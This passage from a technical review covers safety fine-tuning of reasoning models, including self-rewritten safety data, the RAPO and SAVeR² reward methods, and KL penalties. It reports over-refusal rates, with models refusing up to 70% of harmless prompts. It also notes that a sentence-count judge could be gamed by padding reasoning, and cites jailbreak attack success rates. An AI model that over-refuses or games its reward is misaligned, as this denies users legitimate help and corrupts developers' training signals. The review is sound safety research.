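Huang and colleagues suspected that SafeChain reduced the DeepSeek model's capabilities so little because another DeepSeek model had written it. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a method on this idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Before training, they had the model restate each thought and answer from the safety data in its own words. They kept the original text if a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or contained comments on the task instead of a restatement. They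 then trained the model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

They tested the method on s1.1-7B with three datasets. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and answered 38.3% of harmful prompts safely, averaged over three safety tests:

| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Safe answers, original text | Safe answers, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
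| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting the text recovered three quarters of the reasoning ability lost to DirectRefusal. It helped much less with STAR-1, whose original text did less damage.

The safety averages obscure a loss of safety on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, where rewriting DirectRefusal raised the attack success rate from 1.2% to 8.8%. With s1.1-32B, the rate rose from 8.4% to 18.0%, while average reasoning accuracy recovered from 47.0% to 60.1%. Some of the recovered reasoning accuracy therefore came with a loss of safety, as it does when a developer raises β.

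Xie and colleagues also found that training on ten examples was enough to raise average safety to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. But these models refused between 48% and 70% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Training on ten examples from R1-ACT, all of them harmful requests, led to a refusal rate of 56%, compared with 19% for the full dataset, which also includes harmless requests.

### Whether distance explains the loss

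There is a mathematical reason to prefer the model's own words. Suppose the reference model answers a prompt safely with probability s, and let π_safe be the distribution of its safe answers alone. If training moves the model to a distribution q that contains only safe answers, its divergence from the reference is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-\ln s+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{safe}}).$$

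The first term is unavoidable if the model is to become safe, but it is only 0.9 nats at s = 0.4. The second term is zero if the model learns from its own safe answers, and positive if the answers come from elsewhere and are distributed differently. If every training example has the same 30-token reply, and the reference model assigns each token a log-probability of −1, the two terms total 30 nats.

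*ThinkSafe* (2026) trains a model on answers that the model itself writes after a prompt steers it towards refusal. The paper proves that the model's own safe answers are the closest possible safe target, but notes that this closeness does not by itself determine how well the trained model performs.

Xie and colleagues looked for a link between drift and lost accuracy by comparing the trained models' answers on MATH-500 with the original model's. As the number of original DirectRefusal examples rose from 100 to 300 to 600, the answers became less similar to the original model's and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. In a second experiment, they kept the total at 600 examples and increased the share that was rewritten from none to all. The answers became more similar to the original model's, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%.

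These results fit the view that drift causes the loss, as does the earlier finding that KL divergence predicts forgetting, but they are not a strong test of it. Xie and colleagues measured text similarity instead of KL divergence, and they measured it on mathematics answers. A model that starts getting problems wrong will write different answers whatever caused the errors, so part of the correlation would appear even if drift were not the cause. They also report that the models kept repeating refusal phrases from the safety data, which suggests that some of the lost accuracy was due to over-refusal.

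Two further problems make the size of the effect uncertain. Accuracy after training on 600 original examples is 16.4% in one experiment and 29.0% in the other. Rewriting also does more than bring the examples closer to the model's own outputs. It replaces DirectRefusal's single fixed thought with varied ones, which are probably longer, and either change could protect reasoning. Researchers could separate these explanations by having a different model rewrite the same examples at the same length.

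The best result in the study came from training a low-rank adapter on rewritten data at a fifth of the usual learning rate. The model gave safe answers 98.7% of the time and averaged 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above its starting score. Training with the same adapter settings on the original data changed none of the three safety scores, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the data. But the successful run shows that s1.1-7B could become much safer without a measurable loss of reasoning.

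### Rewarding safe reasoning

Reinforcement learning trains the model on chains of thought it generates itself, which should keep it closer to the original model. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that supervised safety training degraded reasoning, while reinforcement learning improved both safety and reasoning, but notes that these results may depend on the biases of its reward models.

#### RAPO

*RAPO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for reasoning about safety as much as the prompt requires. The researchers had noticed that Qwen3-1.7B complied with 9% of plainly worded harmful requests and 58% of the most heavily disguised ones. When the model refused, safety made up 55% of its reasoning on the plain requests and 25% on the disguised ones. When it complied, the shares were 27% and 6%.

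They explain this with a simplified model in which a harmful goal is mixed with k harmless ideas, such as a role-play setting. The mixture dilutes the signal of harm to 1/(k + 1) of its strength, so the number of safety-related steps needed for a refusal grows in proportion to k. The measured shares are consistent with this but do not prove it, since a model that is already going to refuse will write more about safety.

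Training begins with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to open its thought with a paragraph on safety. GRPO then adds two rewards:

- The safety paragraph earns 1 if its depth suits the prompt, 0 if it is too short or too long, and −1 if it is not a safety analysis.
- The final answer earns 1 for refusing a harmful request or helping with a harmless one, and −1 otherwise.

The judge is the original model with special instructions. Those instructions define suitable depth largely by sentence count: two to four for a simple prompt, five to eight for an indirect one and more than eight for a complex one. A model could therefore get some of the reward by padding its analysis.

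| Model | WildJailbreak attack success | XSTest harmless prompts refused | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.3% → 7.4% | 0.8% → 9.6% | 63.0% → 60.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.9% → 15.8% | 2.4% → 8.8% | 41.9% → 41.1% |
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5B | 68.7% → 5.6% | 4.0% → 6.4% | 31.2% → 30.3% |

The loss on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, is small compared with the losses in *Safety Tax*, but multiple-choice questions are a less demanding test of long reasoning than competition mathematics. For Qwen3-1.7B, the supervised stage had already lowered the score to 40.9%, so the reinforcement learning stage caused no measurable further loss.

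Wei and colleagues do not state a KL coefficient, and none of their experiments varies one.

#### SAVeR²

Sun and colleagues divide safety into four rewards, each worth up to 1 point and scored by GPT-4o. The model earns them for identifying the risk in its thought, leaving harmful content out of both its thought and its answer, keeping the two consistent, and offering useful advice along with a refusal. The same GRPO run includes mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers.

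The method also uses the gradient projection described earlier, but only when the safety gradient g and the reasoning gradient h conflict. If g = (2, 2) and h = (1, 3), they don't conflict, so g stays the same. If g = (2, −1) and h is still (1, 3), they conflict, and the projection changes g to (2.1, −0.7), which no longer opposes h. To avoid weakening the safety gradient too much, the method calculates h only from the reasoning problems that conflict least with g. This leaves out the problems that safety training is most likely to harm, so the protection is incomplete.

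Sun and colleagues set the KL coefficient to 0.001 for models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and to 0.01 for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. They varied the weights of the safety rewards but report no test of different KL coefficients. With GRPO's rescaled rewards, a coefficient of 0.001 restrains a model very little. The low divergence they found on general prompts is probably due more to the mixed training data, the projection and the short runs, which lasted at most 160 steps for the smaller models, than to the KL penalty.

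With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 46.8% to 1.6%. The average score over five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell only from 65.5% to 64.8%, but the score on one of the coding tests fell by 6 points, or 10 of its 166 problems. Without the projection and the selection of reasoning problems, the model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 1.2 points lower on that coding test, though both differences are small enough to be noise.

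Rewarding the thought itself made a clear difference on another benchmark, which checks whether a model's thought correctly identifies the risks in a request. The original model did so 25% of the time. Ordinary GRPO with a single safety reward raised this only to 27%, although 99% of its final answers were safe. SAVeR², which rewards the thought, reached 78%.

The main weakness is over-refusal. The headline safety scores match those of a version trained without harmless prompts, which refused 47.7% of harmless requests across three tests, up from 4.7% before safety training. Adding harmless prompts and rewarding the model for answering them cut this to 22.3%, but the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose to 4.4%. The reasoning scores also appear to come from the version trained without harmless prompts, so they don't show that one model can be safe, helpful and equally good at reasoning.

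#### Supervised training compared with reinforcement learning

The same tests suggest that the choice between supervised training and reinforcement learning matters less than *Beyond SFT* implies. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 61.5% on general skills after supervised training on STAR-1 and 61.8% after ordinary GRPO, a drop of about 4 points in each case. In the study by Xie and colleagues, s1.1-7B lost 17 points after training on STAR-1. That study used different tests, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the match between data and model, or the training settings, mattered more than the type of training.

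So neither RAPO nor SAVeR² helps a developer choose β. Shen and colleagues did sweep β in safety training with a GRPO-style algorithm, but apparently on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model.

### Why reasoning recipes drop the KL penalty

Many developers now train reasoning models with no KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an influential open recipe, explains that ordinary preference training aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it began, whereas a model learning to write long chains of thought has to move far. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) likewise notes that a model can diverge greatly from its initial reference model over thousands of training steps.

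The need for the penalty also depends on the kind of reward. *DAPO* uses a rule instead of a reward model, giving 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for any other. The model being trained can't raise its score by exploiting a reward model's biases, so one of the original reasons for the penalty largely disappears.

Experiments mostly support a weak penalty for mathematics. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength varies by subject, and that mathematics can improve with a weak penalty or none. *F-GRPO* (2026) uses no penalty in its main runs, and in a separate comparison a strength of 0.001 worked better than 0.01. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), raising the penalty strength β to 0.04 delayed the collapse of training, but accuracy was much lower than with the paper's own method of varying the prompts.

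The KL penalty's poor reputation may come partly from how GRPO calculates it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics at β = 0.1 with several forms of the penalty. The usual GRPO form, which puts the k3 estimate directly in the loss, gives a biased gradient and did worse than every unbiased form tested. *DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects this bias by weighting the estimate by how much the model has changed since it wrote the answer. A developer who finds that a KL penalty hurts reasoning should therefore check the estimator before concluding that β was too high.

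Other evidence supports keeping a penalty. *APO* (2025) trained models that handle both images and text. Without the penalty, they learned faster and did better at visual mathematics for most of the run, but training was less stable and they scored lower on general benchmarks. *Scaling Up RL* kept the penalty because it preserved variety in the model's answers and reduced overfitting to misleading rewards.

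*Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found that removing the penalty made only small differences. With ordinary GRPO, which rewards correct answers, accuracy rose and answers became longer. With an added reward for concise answers, accuracy fell and answers became shorter. In both cases, the model moved further towards what its reward favoured most.

### Adding safety rewards to the same run

One reason to drop the KL penalty from a reasoning run is that a rule can check answers such as sums. This reason no longer applies when a developer adds safety prompts, because a safety reward usually comes from another model, which makes mistakes.

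GRPO can amplify small scoring errors. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to refusals of a harmless question and 0.8 to good answers, and the model's sampled answers are half of each. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns these scores into +1 and −1, the same values that scores of 1 and 0 would produce. Without a regularisation penalty, only the length of the run limits how far the model moves towards refusing every time.

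The mathematics and coding rewards protect the skills they test. When Sun and colleagues left general reasoning data out of their training mixture, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 3.6 points lower on the coding test. But the rewards don't directly protect translation, open-ended writing or any other skill without its own reward. A KL penalty could still protect those skills.

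The separate penalty on ordinary prompts suggested earlier could also be used in such a run. Mathematics and code could have little or no penalty, since their rewards are reliable and the model may need to change a lot. Safety prompts could have a moderate penalty, and ordinary conversation a stronger one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* supports varying the penalty's strength by subject, but none of these studies tests this combination with safety rewards.

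If safety training follows reasoning training as a separate stage, the reference model should be the finished reasoning model. Penalising drift from the model as it was before reasoning training would pull the trained model back towards shorter and less accurate thinking. In a combined run, there is no finished reasoning model at the start, so the developer can either leave mathematics out of the penalty or update the reference as the model improves. As described earlier, updating the reference also carries over any over-refusal the model has already learned.
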